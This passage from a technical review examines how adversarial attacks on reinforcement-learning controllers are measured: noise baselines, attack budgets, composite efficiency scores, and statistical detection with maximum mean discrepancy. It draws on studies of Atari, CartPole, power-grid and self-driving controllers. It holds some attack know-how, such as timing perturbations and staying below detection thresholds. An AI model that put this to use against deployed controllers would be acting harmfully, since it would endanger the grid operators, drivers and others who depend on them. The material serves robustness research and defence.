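Even with perfectly matched noise, the ratio depends on how many readings the controller receives. Take a controller with $d$ readings and a linear output, $y = \sum_i w_i o_i$. A perturbation changes the output by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. The worst perturbation moves each reading by epsilon in the direction of its weight's sign, so that all the contributions add up:

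$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

With random signs, the contributions partly cancel. Their sum is zero on average, and because the signs are independent, its mean square is $\varepsilon^2\sum_i w_i^2$. The typical (root-mean-square) effect is therefore $\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2$, which gives

$$\frac{\text{effect of the attack}}{\text{typical effect of random signs}} = \frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2} \le \sqrt{d}$$

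The ratio is 1 if the output depends on a single reading and $\sqrt{d}$ if all the weights have the same size. With two weights, 3 and 4, it is 7/5, or 1.4.

The battery controller that Broda-Milian and colleagues tested receives 31 readings, so the limit is 5.6. A typical Atari controller receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so the limit is 168. An effect ratio of 5 would be close to the maximum for a linear controller with 31 readings, but far below it for one with 28,224. Ratios from different tasks are therefore a poor guide to which attack is better designed or which controller is weaker. Uniform noise raises both limits by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, to 9.6 and 291.

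The ratio of the attack's effect to the noise's also depends on the measure. Near a smooth optimum, regret grows with the square of the action error, so a ratio of 5.6 in action error becomes 31 in regret. The budget ratio is 5.6 for either measure, because noise with 5.6 times the epsilon matches both the attack's typical action error and its average regret. This is a good reason to prefer the budget ratio when there is time for the extra runs.

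In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the L2 budgets needed to change a classifier's label by moving an input in a random direction and in the worst direction. They proved that, for a linear classifier, the random direction requires a perturbation about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large. The same holds approximately for a nonlinear classifier if its decision boundary curves gently enough.

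The theorem also covers an attacker who finds the best perturbation within a randomly chosen set of $m$ dimensions. The factor then falls to about $\sqrt{d/m}$. If the attacker searches 1 per cent of the dimensions, the factor is about 10 for any input size. For a purely random direction, it is 168 when the input has 28,224 numbers. An attacker who knows little about the controller may therefore still do much better than random noise.

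An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), gives a linear example with $d = 2{,}500$ input dimensions, so $\sqrt{d} = 50$. Random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the worst-case perturbation to change the label. The exact factor depends on how often the noise must change the label to count as successful, so reports of a budget ratio should state that threshold.

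### Early tests on Pong and a delivery vehicle

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, made one of the first comparisons between adversarial perturbations and random noise for a learned controller. Their Pong controller received a single frame of 42 × 42 pixels. They altered every frame, either with FGSM at an epsilon of 0.001 or 0.005 or with uniform noise between 0 and a limit $\beta$. The noise did little harm at a $\beta$ of up to 0.02 but severely reduced performance at 0.05 or more. FGSM succeeded at its much smaller epsilon values.

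An epsilon of 0.001 was enough for the attack, but noise needed a limit more than 20 times as large to do severe damage. In root-mean-square size the factor is about 12, because uniform noise seldom reaches its limit. Kos and Song call the attack "an order of magnitude" more effective in their introduction and "orders of magnitude" more effective in their results. The sizes they tested fit "an order of magnitude" better. For a linear controller with 1,764 pixels, the factor could be at most 42.

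The noise was also an unusual control because it could only brighten pixels. It therefore combined random speckle with a general brightening of the frame, and the experiment can't show which of the two disrupted the controller at a $\beta$ of 0.05.

The linear calculation is only a rough guide to such a network. Kos and Song mapped the controller's preferred action around one frame, with the attack's direction along one axis and a random direction along the other. The map was a patchwork of different actions, even after they merged actions that move the paddle the same way.

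Three years later, *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) reported a better-matched test on a controller with far fewer readings. The controller, a DQN, manages an electric delivery vehicle with a small engine that can recharge the battery. During a trip, it adjusts the expected trip length, which determines when the engine runs. It takes seven readings, each scaled from 0 to 1, including the battery charge, the distance travelled and the vehicle's position. The score is an average over 52 recorded trips of 38 to 57 miles.

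Wang and colleagues used random signs and uniform noise as controls, with ten runs at each epsilon, and compared them with FGSM and two variants that limit the L1 or L2 norm. They found that all three attacks lowered the score more than either kind of noise did. At the same epsilon, the attacks led to much worse scores than noise, and they needed much smaller changes to reach the same low score.

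Random signs are a suitable baseline for all three attacks, because Wang and colleagues scaled the L1 and L2 limits to the size that random signs have in each norm. For a linear output with seven readings, FGSM has at most $\sqrt{7}$ (about 2.6) times the typical effect of random signs, the L2 variant has exactly $\sqrt{7}$ times that effect, and the L1 variant has between $\sqrt{7}$ and 7 times. This would explain why the L1 attack did best in most of their tests. It applies the whole budget to the most influential reading, so an epsilon of 0.05 changes that reading by 0.35, which Wang and colleagues note is much easier to detect.

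Comparing an attack with random noise of the same size is most useful when the attack is weak. Wang and colleagues used substitute controllers to make black-box attacks. These did less harm than the white-box attacks and usually, but not always, did more harm than noise. A drop in score under a transferred attack may therefore only reflect how the controller responds to any disturbance of that size.

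### When random disturbance is already severe

Noise can also do so much harm that it leaves the attacker little to add. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, tested contest-winning controllers for a simulated power grid. Their attacker disconnects power lines instead of altering observations, so the random baseline disconnects lines at random. Both could attack once every 50 steps and choose only from a limited set of lines, which excluded those whose loss causes an immediate blackout.

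| Controller and grid | Reward, no attack | Random lines | Learned attacker | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 14-bus grid | 73.8 | 19.0 | −15.4 | 1.6 |
| KAIST, 118-bus grid | 41.2 | −67.6 | −80.8 | 1.1 |
| PARL, 118-bus grid (thousands) | 772.9 | 94.7 | 6.0 | 1.1 |

Random disconnections alone reduced the controllers' reward by more than 70 per cent in every case. Favouring the most heavily loaded lines made little difference to the KAIST controller and did less harm to the PARL controller than choosing lines at random. Much of the damage therefore arises because the controllers perform badly after losing almost any line, and storms and maintenance can also disconnect lines.

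The low ratios understate the difference between the learned attacker and random disconnections. The PARL controller's reward cannot fall below zero, and random disconnections had already removed 88 per cent of it, so no attacker could have achieved a ratio above 1.14. The time to a blackout shows the difference much more clearly. The PARL controller kept the grid running for an average of 104 steps with random disconnections and 7 steps with the learned attacker. At five minutes per step, that is almost nine hours compared with 35 minutes.

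On the 118-bus grid, training the KAIST controller against the learned attacker raised its reward from −72.1 to −24.1 under random disconnections and from −76.5 to −39.0 under the learned attacker.

### Random baselines in recent studies

Random baselines are common in studies from 2025 and 2026, but they differ in what they can rule out. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses uniform noise to test whether unstructured disturbance alone causes safety violations. Even if uniform noise causes none, random-sign noise might, because it is larger within the same epsilon. *SAJA* (2025), which attacks a group of controllers through both their observations and their actions, uses random signs at the full epsilon. It applies them to the observations, to the actions and to both together, which shows whether either channel is fragile by itself.

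*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a finer comparison, using a controller for the running robot HalfCheetah and a range of perturbation sizes. It compares perturbations in a random direction with two attacks, one that lowers the controller's estimated return and one that steers its action towards a randomly chosen nearby target. The second attack exploits the readings to which the controller is sensitive, but its target is not chosen to do harm. If it does as much damage as the first attack, the damage comes from moving the action at all, whereas if it does much less, the direction of the movement matters.

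Andam and colleagues tested attacks on teams of cooperating controllers in 22 tasks, with 50 episodes per result. One attack, which cannot read the observations, adds a fixed pattern to each controller's readings. The patterns are unrelated to one another, so the controllers get inconsistent pictures of the same scene. In the warehouse and food-gathering tasks, this attack consistently did more harm than the worst random noise, which suggests that the mismatch between the patterns matters. In three of the six StarCraft battles, it did hardly more harm than noise. The attack and the noise were not perfectly matched in size, because the patterns leave some readings unchanged. In one of those three battles, the patterns alter only 64 of 105 readings, while random-sign noise alters all of them.

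The attack on safe controllers by Fan and colleagues did more harm than every random baseline in 12 of 15 settings and less harm than noise in the other three. In their CarCircle task, adversarial training cut the safety cost under noise from 48 to 15 or less, but cut the safety cost under attack only from 97 to between 65 and 72. The effect ratio therefore rose from 2 to more than 4, although the controller became safer under both noise and attack.

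## The adversarial budget: what the attacker had to spend

The *adversarial budget* is the full set of limits on an attack, including how much it can change each reading, how many readings it can change, and how often. Comparing an attack with random noise of the same epsilon controls only for the size of the perturbation. Changing one reading of a battery controller by 0.05 for a single hour is a very different attack from changing all 31 readings by 0.05 every hour, yet both have the same epsilon. Unless the full budget is reported, a reader cannot tell whether a large regret came from a weak controller or from loose limits on the attack.

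### Size, features and steps

Behzadan and Hsu define the budget by one or more of three limits: how many features the attacker can change in an observation, how many observations the attacker can change, and the probability of perturbing each observation. Their definition omits the size of the change because they assume that every perturbation works. Other studies state a maximum size, epsilon, and let the attacker perturb every feature at every step. A full description of the budget includes the size of the change, the norm used to measure it, and the number of features and steps the attacker can perturb.

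Limiting the probability of an attack at each step is different from limiting the total number of attacks, even if both give the same number on average. With a probability of 0.2, an attacker perturbs about 40 steps in a 200-step episode (usually between 29 and 51), chosen at random. A fixed budget of 40 is more generous because the attacker can save the attacks for the steps where a wrong action does the most harm.

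### Access, queries and computing time

An attack also requires access to the controller and time to compute the perturbation. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) classifies attacks by these requirements. White-box FGSM needs the network's architecture and parameters. An attack transferred from a substitute controller doesn't need these or any queries to the real controller, but in the version the paper describes, the attacker has the same environment and knows the training algorithm.

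Another kind of black-box attack queries the controller with slightly altered readings to estimate how its output responds. The basic method takes two queries per reading, which is 62 for a battery controller with 31 readings and 56,448 for an Atari controller with 28,224 inputs. At 60 frames per second, the Atari attack would need about 3.4 million queries a second, and Pan, Xiao and colleagues consider it too slow to run during play. They reduce the number of queries by estimating the response to only some of the pixels, or by applying a perturbation from a few frames to later ones.

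A query limit means different things depending on where the controller runs. If the manufacturer ships a copy to every customer, the attacker can query that copy in private, limited only by computing time. If the controller is an online service, the operator can count the requests.

Computing time matters mainly in fast tasks. An attacker on a battery controller that acts once an hour has 3,600 seconds to compute each perturbation, while one on a task running at 60 frames per second has 16.7 milliseconds. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* reports 0.027 milliseconds per step for an attack that adds the same precomputed pattern to every observation, compared with about 1.8 milliseconds for earlier attacks. The lower figure excludes the work of finding the pattern. Both times would be short enough for 60 frames per second on that hardware.

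Papers should list access, queries and time separately from epsilon and the number of steps, because the first three determine who could carry out the attack and the other two determine what reaches the controller. A detector that checks only the controller's readings receives the same data whether the perturbation took a millisecond or a day to compute.

### One epsilon, several sizes

An epsilon is a single budget only if the readings share a scale. CartPole, a standard test in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, has four readings. The cart's position runs from −4.8 to 4.8 and the pole's angle from −24 to 24 degrees, or about −0.42 to 0.42 radians. The other two readings are velocities, which have no limits.

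Without scaling, an epsilon of 0.1 is 1 per cent of the position's range and 12 per cent of the angle's range in radians. An angle of 0.1 radians is 5.7 degrees, almost half the 12-degree tilt that ends the episode. If the program records the angle in degrees, the same epsilon is 0.2 per cent of the range, which makes the attack on the angle 57 times weaker with no change in the stated budget.

Dividing each reading by its range solves the problem for position and angle but not for the velocities, which have no finite range. An experimenter can divide those by their standard deviation in clean runs instead. A single outlier can also inflate a range taken from data. If a power price usually lies between €0.10 and €0.40 but once reached €3.00, five per cent of the full range is about €0.15, nearly half the usual range. For a weekend flag that is always 0 or 1, even a change of 0.05 is easy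 to spot because the resulting value never occurs in clean data.

### What a norm leaves out

Researchers often assume that nobody would notice a change to an image if its norm is small. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tests this assumption on Atari controllers. It compares the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation, with ordinary image changes such as blurring, a slight rotation or a slight change of perspective. These changes require no knowledge of the controller.

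Korkmaz measures visibility with LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. The method passes both images through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal activations:

$$d(s,\hat{s}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\| w_l \odot \left(y^l_{hw} - \hat{y}^l_{hw}\right)\right\|_2^2$$

Here $y^l_{hw}$ and $\hat{y}^l_{hw}$ are the normalized activations of layer $l$ at position $(h, w)$ for the original and changed images, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and $w_l$ weights its channels. Identical images have a distance of 0. In the table, "loss" is the regret divided by the gap between the clean score and a fixed minimum score.

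| Change | Pong: loss | Pong: distance | BankHeist: loss | BankHeist: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.982 | 0.066 |
| Perspective | 0.996 | 0.014 | 0.998 | 0.040 |
| Rotation | 0.990 | 0.102 | 0.997 | 0.052 |
| Brightness and contrast | 1.000 | 0.219 | 0.966 | 0.031 |
| Blurring | 1.000 | 0.035 | 0.979 | 0.167 |

In Pong, the change of perspective had a distance 44 times smaller than that of the Carlini–Wagner attack and did as much harm. But the ordinary changes were sometimes more visible than the attack. Blurring had 2.5 times the attack's distance in BankHeist and was also more visible in TimePilot.

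The L-infinity norm can be a poor measure of how visible a perturbation is. If a white ball on a black background moves by one pixel, the pixels at its edge switch between black and white, so the norm is the largest possible, although the picture looks almost the same. An epsilon of 8/255 rules out this shift but allows a faint grain over the entire screen, which a viewer may notice more easily.

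LPIPS only approximates human perception. Its designers fitted it to people's judgements about photographs, and a game screen with a few flat shapes is a different kind of image. The Pong result is still good evidence that a norm is a poor measure of visibility, because LPIPS would have to be very inaccurate to account for a 44-fold difference.

Defences designed for one kind of budget may not help with another. Korkmaz found that brightening the image over a certain range ruined a controller trained to resist norm-limited attacks but hardly affected an ordinary one. Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training produces more robust controllers, though the study's results are mixed. In BankHeist, blurring removed 98 per cent of the ordinary controller's score but only 0.3 per cent of an SA-trained controller's.

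### Resilience and robustness in CartPole

Behzadan and Hsu use the number of attacked steps to define two measures. *Test-time resilience* is the smallest number of perturbations that causes the maximum regret. They measure *test-time robustness* by the largest regret an attacker can cause with a fixed number of perturbations, so a lower figure means a more robust controller.

The experiment used three CartPole controllers, trained with DQN, PPO2 and A2C. A controller earns one point per step, and the episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, the cart moves too far from the center or 500 steps have passed. Each controller had its own attacker, a DQN trained to decide at every step whether to interfere. The attacker loses one point each time it interferes, and at the end of the episode it receives 500 minus the controller's score.

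Behzadan and Hsu assume that whenever the attacker interferes, some perturbation of the readings makes the controller take the action with the lowest estimated value. This assumption lets them measure how badly the task goes once an action has changed, without measuring how easily false readings change an action.

| Controller | Perturbations for maximum regret | Regret reached | Steps before the end | Regret with 5 perturbations |
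|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491.15 | 8.9 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490.47 | 9.5 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488.16 | 11.8 | 224 |

The number of steps in an episode is 500 minus the regret. The attacked episodes lasted only 9 to 12 steps, and the attacker interfered in about three-quarters of them. The highest regret was 492, or an episode of 8 steps. A pole takes some time to fall even if every push is wrong, so the resilience figures probably depend more on the physics of the pole than on the controllers, which would explain why the figures are so close.

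The short episodes also explain why the attackers mostly perturbed the first steps, since an episode that ends after ten steps has no late steps to attack. Every step in CartPole earns the same reward, so an attacker also gains most by ending the episode early. Behzadan and Hsu say the early perturbations contradict an assumption by Lin and colleagues that perturbations work best towards the end of an episode. In a game where most of the reward comes at the end, though, the best time to attack could be much later.

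The controllers differ far more with five perturbations, but these figures are less reliable. They come from the attackers' training and have no measure of spread. The attackers could also exceed the limit of five, losing five points for each extra perturbation. Against the A2C controller, an attacker that made four more would have lost 20 points but raised the regret by about 264, so a fully trained attacker should have exceeded the limit. The regret of 224 may therefore come from an attacker that was still learning. DQN was the weakest controller and A2C the strongest by both measures, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

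Behzadan and Hsu call their resilience figures a loose lower bound on the number of perturbations needed. A real attacker would need more if some perturbations failed. At a 50 per cent success rate, changing seven actions takes 14 attempts on average, and the controller could straighten the pole during the failed ones. But a better attacker than the trained one might topple the pole with fewer perturbations, so the figures are estimates that could be too high or too low.

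### Regret as a curve

A plot of the largest possible regret at each budget gives both robustness and resilience. Robustness is the curve's value at a chosen budget, and resilience is the budget at which the curve reaches its maximum.

Either number alone can obscure most of the difference between controllers. With ten perturbations, the three CartPole controllers look equally weak, because fewer than ten are enough to end the episode almost at once. With five, regret is 94 per cent of the maximum for DQN but 46 per cent for A2C. Resilience also changes if the experimenter sets the threshold slightly below the maximum regret. At a threshold of 450 points, DQN's resilience falls from about seven perturbations to at most five.

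Averaging over several budgets also loses information. If one controller's regrets at three increasing budgets are 0, 0 and 90 and another's are 30, 30 and 30, both average 30. The first controller is the better choice if the operator can keep attackers to the two smaller budgets.

Measured curves sometimes fall as the budget grows, although the true curve cannot, because an attacker with a larger budget can leave part of it unused. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) attacked simulated self-driving cars in episodes of at most 30 steps, with separate limits on epsilon and on the number of attacks. The table shows how often an attacker trained on recordings of earlier successful attacks caused a collision.

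| Epsilon | Most attacks allowed | Collisions, left turn | Collisions, motorway merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 51% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 7 | 67% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 69% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 83% | 46% |

In the merging task, doubling epsilon reduced the collision rate for both numbers of attacks tested. A perfect attacker could have kept to the smaller perturbations and done at least as well, so this attacker most likely used the larger allowance badly. The measure itself can also cause a fall. In the DroneCircle task, for example, crashes cut episodes short and so lowered the total safety cost. A worst-case plot can show, for each budget, the highest regret found at that budget or any smaller one.

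The table also shows that the relative effect of each part of the budget varies between scenarios. In the left turn, three more attacks raised the collision rate about as much as doubling epsilon. In the merge, three more attacks more than tripled the collision rate at the smaller epsilon, while doubling epsilon did not raise it. Varying epsilon alone would not have revealed this difference, so studies that limit both epsilon and the number of attacks should vary both.

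### Attacks on selected steps

Researchers have long known that an attacker need not perturb every step. The 2017 attack by Lin and colleagues, which needed only a quarter of the observations, chose its moments with a simple rule. It attacked when the gap between the policy's most and least preferred actions,

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s),$$

exceeded a threshold. For a DQN, the rule uses action values converted to probabilities. A strong preference suggests that the choice matters, but the rule considers only the current step and someone has to set the threshold by hand. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that some papers do the reverse for the sake of stealth and attack only when the action values are close together.

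Li and colleagues instead trained an attacker to learn when to strike. To illustrate their way of scoring attacks, they list three cases from Pong:

| Steps attacked | Success rate per attack | Pong score | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 100% | −9.38 | 0.58 |
| 15% | 100% | −8.69 | 0.78 |
| 4% | 98% | −11.44 | 0.86 |

Attacking 4 per cent of the steps left the controller with a lower score than attacking 56 per cent. The difference of two points may be chance, since each result is an average of three tests. Li and colleagues also do not say which attack was used in each case, so the perturbation method may have differed as well as the timing. But the damage was similar even though one attack used 14 times as large a share of the steps, and neither the success rate nor the Pong score would show that difference.

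The share of steps attacked can mislead when the attack changes the length of the episode. Seven perturbations are 78 per cent of a CartPole episode that ends after nine steps, but 1.4 per cent of one that runs for 500. An attack that topples the pole quickly therefore appears to need many perturbations, while one that keeps a robot wandering until time runs out appears to need few. Reporting the number of attacked steps alongside the share avoids this confusion.

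### Scores that merge effect and budget

Several studies combine damage and budget into one score, which makes it easy to rank attacks. The ranking then depends on how the formula weighs one against the other. Li and colleagues' merged score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\text{ASR} - \text{share of steps attacked}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{R_{best} - R}{R_{best} - R_{worst}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $R$ is the score under attack, and $R_{best}$ and $R_{worst}$ are the best and worst possible scores. Suppose an attacker changes every action in a game of Pong and the controller loses 21–0. The first bracket is 0 and the fraction is 1, so the merged score is 0.5. Now suppose that another attacker changes one harmless action in 1,000 and the controller still wins 21–0. The first bracket is 0.999 and the fraction is 0, so the merged score is again 0.5. A total defeat and a harmless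 change get the same mark.

By this score, Lin and colleagues' rule did better than attacks spread evenly over the game in Pong, Seaquest and Boxing, but worse in Pac-Man and Fishing Derby. This held for all three perturbation methods tested. The merged score alone does not show whether the rule did less damage or attacked more steps in the two games where it did worse.

Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, attacked agents that track their progress with a *reward machine*, a diagram of the stages of a task. A program reports events such as "the agent has picked up a key", and the attacker hides some of the reports. The thesis rates each attack by an impact score,

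$$\text{IS} = \frac{\alpha\sqrt{F}}{T + \alpha}$$

where $F$ is the share of episodes the agent fails, $T$ is the share of reports the attacker tampers with, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Nodari chose this value by assuming that tampering with 20 per cent of reports gives a 50 per cent chance of detection, and states openly that the assumption is arbitrary.

In a task where the agent must find keys and open doors, one attack hid 0.19 per cent of the reports and caused failure in 66.4 per cent of episodes, for an impact score of 0.81. Another hid 63.9 per cent and caused failure in every episode, but scored only 0.44. The stealthier attack ranks first unless $\alpha$ is above 2.8, so the order here depends little on the arbitrary choice of $\alpha$. The evidence is still thin, because both results come from a single agent. The others trained in the same way had not learned the task properly.

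The formula matters more in a task where the agent looks for a cookie. When Nodari raised the share of random false reports from 30 to 50 per cent, the failure rate rose from 39 to 55 per cent, but the impact score fell from 0.39 to 0.37. Whether the extra failures justified the extra tampering depends on the chance of detection, which the thesis assumes rather than measures.

Fan, Lei and Chang use a formula with a clearer interpretation. Their *attack efficiency* is

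$$\text{AE} = C\,e^{-wn}$$

where $C$ is the collision rate, $n$ the average number of attacks per episode and $w$ a weight, which they set to 0.05. If each attack independently has a probability of $e^{-w}$ of going unnoticed, and every episode contains $n$ attacks, $e^{-wn}$ is the probability that nobody notices any of them. A weight of 0.05 then amounts to a 4.9 per cent chance of detection per attack. An experimenter could estimate that chance with a real detector, although attacks in quick succession are unlikely to be independent.

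The choice of weight can reverse a ranking. Suppose one attack causes collisions in 90 per cent of episodes with five perturbations, and another in 60 per cent with two:

| Weight $w$ | 90% with 5 attacks | 60% with 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The first attack scores higher at a weight of 0.1 but lower at 0.2, and the two tie at $\ln(0.9/0.6)/3$, about 0.135. In terms of detection, the first is better if each perturbation has less than a 13 per cent chance of being noticed.

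The same reversal occurs in the driving study. Against a merging car whose controller was trained with the TD3 algorithm, an attacker that learned without guidance caused collisions in 65.5 per cent of episodes, using 2.51 attacks on average. An attacker guided by recorded attacks caused collisions in 59.7 per cent, using 1.59 on average. The unguided attacker is more efficient at the published weight (0.578 against 0.552), but the guided one is more efficient once the weight exceeds about 0.10.

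Fan, Lei and Chang's method caused more collisions than the three other methods tested against a left-turning car trained with another algorithm, SAC (81.2 per cent, compared with 72.3 to 78.5). It also used slightly fewer attacks than any of them, so it ranks first whatever positive weight is given to the budget. A table that lists damage and budget in separate columns lets readers find such cases and apply their own weight to the rest.

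## Statistical distance between clean and perturbed observations

Epsilon limits how far each reading can move from its true value. A defender who receives only the altered readings cannot measure that movement, but can check whether the readings as a group still look like ordinary ones. One way is to estimate the distance between the distributions that two sets of observations came from. Several studies of adversarial attacks measure this distance with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD).

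### Small changes and shifted distributions

If an attacker swaps a battery controller's noon and midnight temperature readings every day, each perturbation is large, but the set of temperatures stays the same, so a distance that ignores the order of the readings is zero. Adding 0.05 to every price reading is a much smaller change, but it shifts the whole distribution. Adding and subtracting 0.05 in alternate hours has the same epsilon, but it leaves the average price unchanged and only slightly alters the spread.

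Even a small change stands out in a reading that is always 0 or 1, such as the weekend flag. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues note in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) that FGSM attacks on a malware classifier with binary inputs are easy to detect for this reason.

### Calculating MMD by hand

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define MMD as the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, over a chosen class of smooth functions. If the distributions are equal, every function has the same average under both. A *kernel*, which is a measure of similarity between two observations, makes it unnecessary to search through the functions. The Gaussian kernel is

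$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical observations and approaches 0 for distant ones. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity fades. The squared MMD is then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from one distribution, and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. With a Gaussian kernel, this is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

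Take two clean readings, 0 and 1, and add 0.2 to each. With a kernel width of 1, the calculation is as follows:

1. Among the clean readings, the similarities are 1 and 1 (each reading with itself) and 0.607 twice (0 with 1, and 1 with 0). Their average is 0.803.
2. The altered readings, 0.2 and 1.2, are the same distance apart, so their average is also 0.803.
3. Between the sets, the similarities are 0.980, 0.487, 0.726 and 0.980, with an average of 0.793.
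4. The squared MMD is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.793, or about 0.020. The MMD itself is the square root, 0.14.

This is the *biased* estimate. It counts each reading's similarity to itself, so it is positive on average even when both samples come from the same distribution. The *unbiased* estimate omits those terms and can be negative, as it is here (−0.37). A results table should therefore state which estimate it contains and whether the values are squared.

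The size of the perturbations limits the biased MMD between true readings and their altered copies:

$$\text{MMD} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\sigma}$$

In the example, 0.14 is below the limit of 0.2. Small perturbations therefore guarantee a small MMD in this comparison, but the swapped temperatures show that large ones do not always produce a large MMD.

### The choice of kernel width

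The same four readings give very different distances at different widths:

| Kernel width | Squared MMD (biased) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.0004 |

At a very small width, each reading counts as similar only to itself, and the biased estimate approaches $1/m + 1/n$ for any samples of $m$ and $n$ readings with no values in common, attacked or not. At a very large width, all readings count as alike and the distance approaches zero.

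Gretton and colleagues set the width to the median distance between observations in the pooled samples, which would be 0.9 here. They call this a rule of thumb and say the best choice of width is an open research problem. Recalculating the median for every attack changes the scale from one attack to the next, so it is better to fix the width before comparing the attacks' MMDs. The readings also need a common scale, because the kernel uses the distance across all features, and a feature with a large range would otherwise dominate that distance.

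### From a distance to a p-value

An MMD of 0.14 is hard to interpret unless we know how large it would be by chance. A *permutation test* pools the two samples, then repeatedly shuffles the observations, splits them into two new sets and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of splits whose MMD is at least as large as the one observed. The bootstrap is similar but draws the new sets from the pooled data with replacement.

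The readings 0, 0.2, 1 and 1.2 can form two pairs in three ways:

| Split | Squared MMD |
|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {0.2, 1.2} (observed) | 0.0199 |
| {0, 1.2} and {0.2, 1} | 0.0197 |
| {0, 0.2} and {1, 1.2} | 0.767 |

Two of the three values are at least 0.0199, so the p-value is 0.67. The attack changed every reading, but the test provides no evidence of a difference. It could not have provided any, because the smallest possible p-value with three splits is 0.33. A p-value below 0.05 is possible only when each set has at least four readings, which allow 35 splits.

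With more observations, the test can detect smaller distances. Gretton and colleagues give a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5 per cent for any distribution, provided the observations are independent. With a Gaussian kernel, the biased MMD must exceed 0.49 for samples of 100 observations and 0.049 for samples of 10,000. This threshold is very conservative. In a comparison of gene activity in healthy and tumour tissue, with 25 observations of each, the test using this threshold never detected a difference, whereas the bootstrap test detected one in 99 per cent of repetitions.

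Attacking only some of the steps also makes detection harder. Altering a randomly chosen tenth of the observations, rather than all of them, makes the MMD between the true distributions a tenth as large. The smallest MMD the test can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the defender needs about 100 times as many observations to detect the attack.

A high p-value therefore does not show that two distributions are equal. When two distributions are equal, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a p-value of 0.9 is not better evidence of equality than one of 0.3.

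Gretton and colleagues also show that no test can guarantee detection at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how the distributions differ. Suppose someone records 10,000 independent clean observations and later draws 100 of them at random, with replacement. About 61 per cent of the time, no observation is drawn twice, and the 100 are then statistically identical to a fresh clean sample. (The paper's lower bound of 63 per cent is slightly too high for samples this large.) An attacker who replays old clean readings in random order is hard to detect for much the same reason.

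A high p-value is stronger evidence that an attack is hard to detect if the same test, at the same sample size, would have detected a small shift. To check this, an experimenter can add known shifts of increasing size to clean data and report the smallest one the test reliably detects.

### Three comparisons in a control loop

In a control loop, the MMD also depends on which observations the experimenter compares:

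| Comparison | What can increase the distance | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed and true readings of the same attacked run | The perturbations | An experimenter with both versions |
| Attacked run and clean run | The perturbations, their consequences and chance differences between runs | An experimenter who can repeat the run |
| Attacked run and historical data | All of these, plus seasons, new equipment and changed habits | A defender |

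Suppose an attacker falsifies only the electricity price, and the battery stays empty all evening as a result. The charge reading is accurate, so it adds nothing to the distance between that run's perturbed and true readings. But the battery would have been full in a clean run, so the charge reading does add to the distance between the attacked and clean runs. A large MMD between the two runs can therefore come from obvious tampering, successful tampering or both.

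Broda-Milian and colleagues compared perturbed readings with the true ones from the same run, which they call the best case for detection. A defender has only historical data to compare against, so a growing number of electric cars or a change in the weather can raise the MMD without any attack. Comparing this January with earlier Januaries removes some of the seasonal difference but leaves less data.

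### Altered copies and dependent readings

The standard test assumes that observations are independent both within each sample and between the two samples. Comparing true readings with their altered copies violates the second assumption, because every altered reading has its original in the other sample.

If an attack adds 0.2 to each of the clean readings 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the clean and altered readings is 0.018, using a kernel width of 1. Splitting the clean readings into two pairs gives a squared MMD of 0.11, 0.12 or 0.67, depending on the split. By this measure, the altered readings are closer to the clean readings than any two halves of the clean data are to each other.

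The biased estimate shows why. Let $\kappa$ be the average similarity between two independent clean readings. For two independent clean samples of $n$ readings each, the estimated squared MMD averages

$$\frac{2}{n}(1-\kappa)$$

For $n$ otherwise independent readings and their altered copies, it averages

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\text{MMD}^2 + \frac{2}{n}(1-\kappa_{copy})$$

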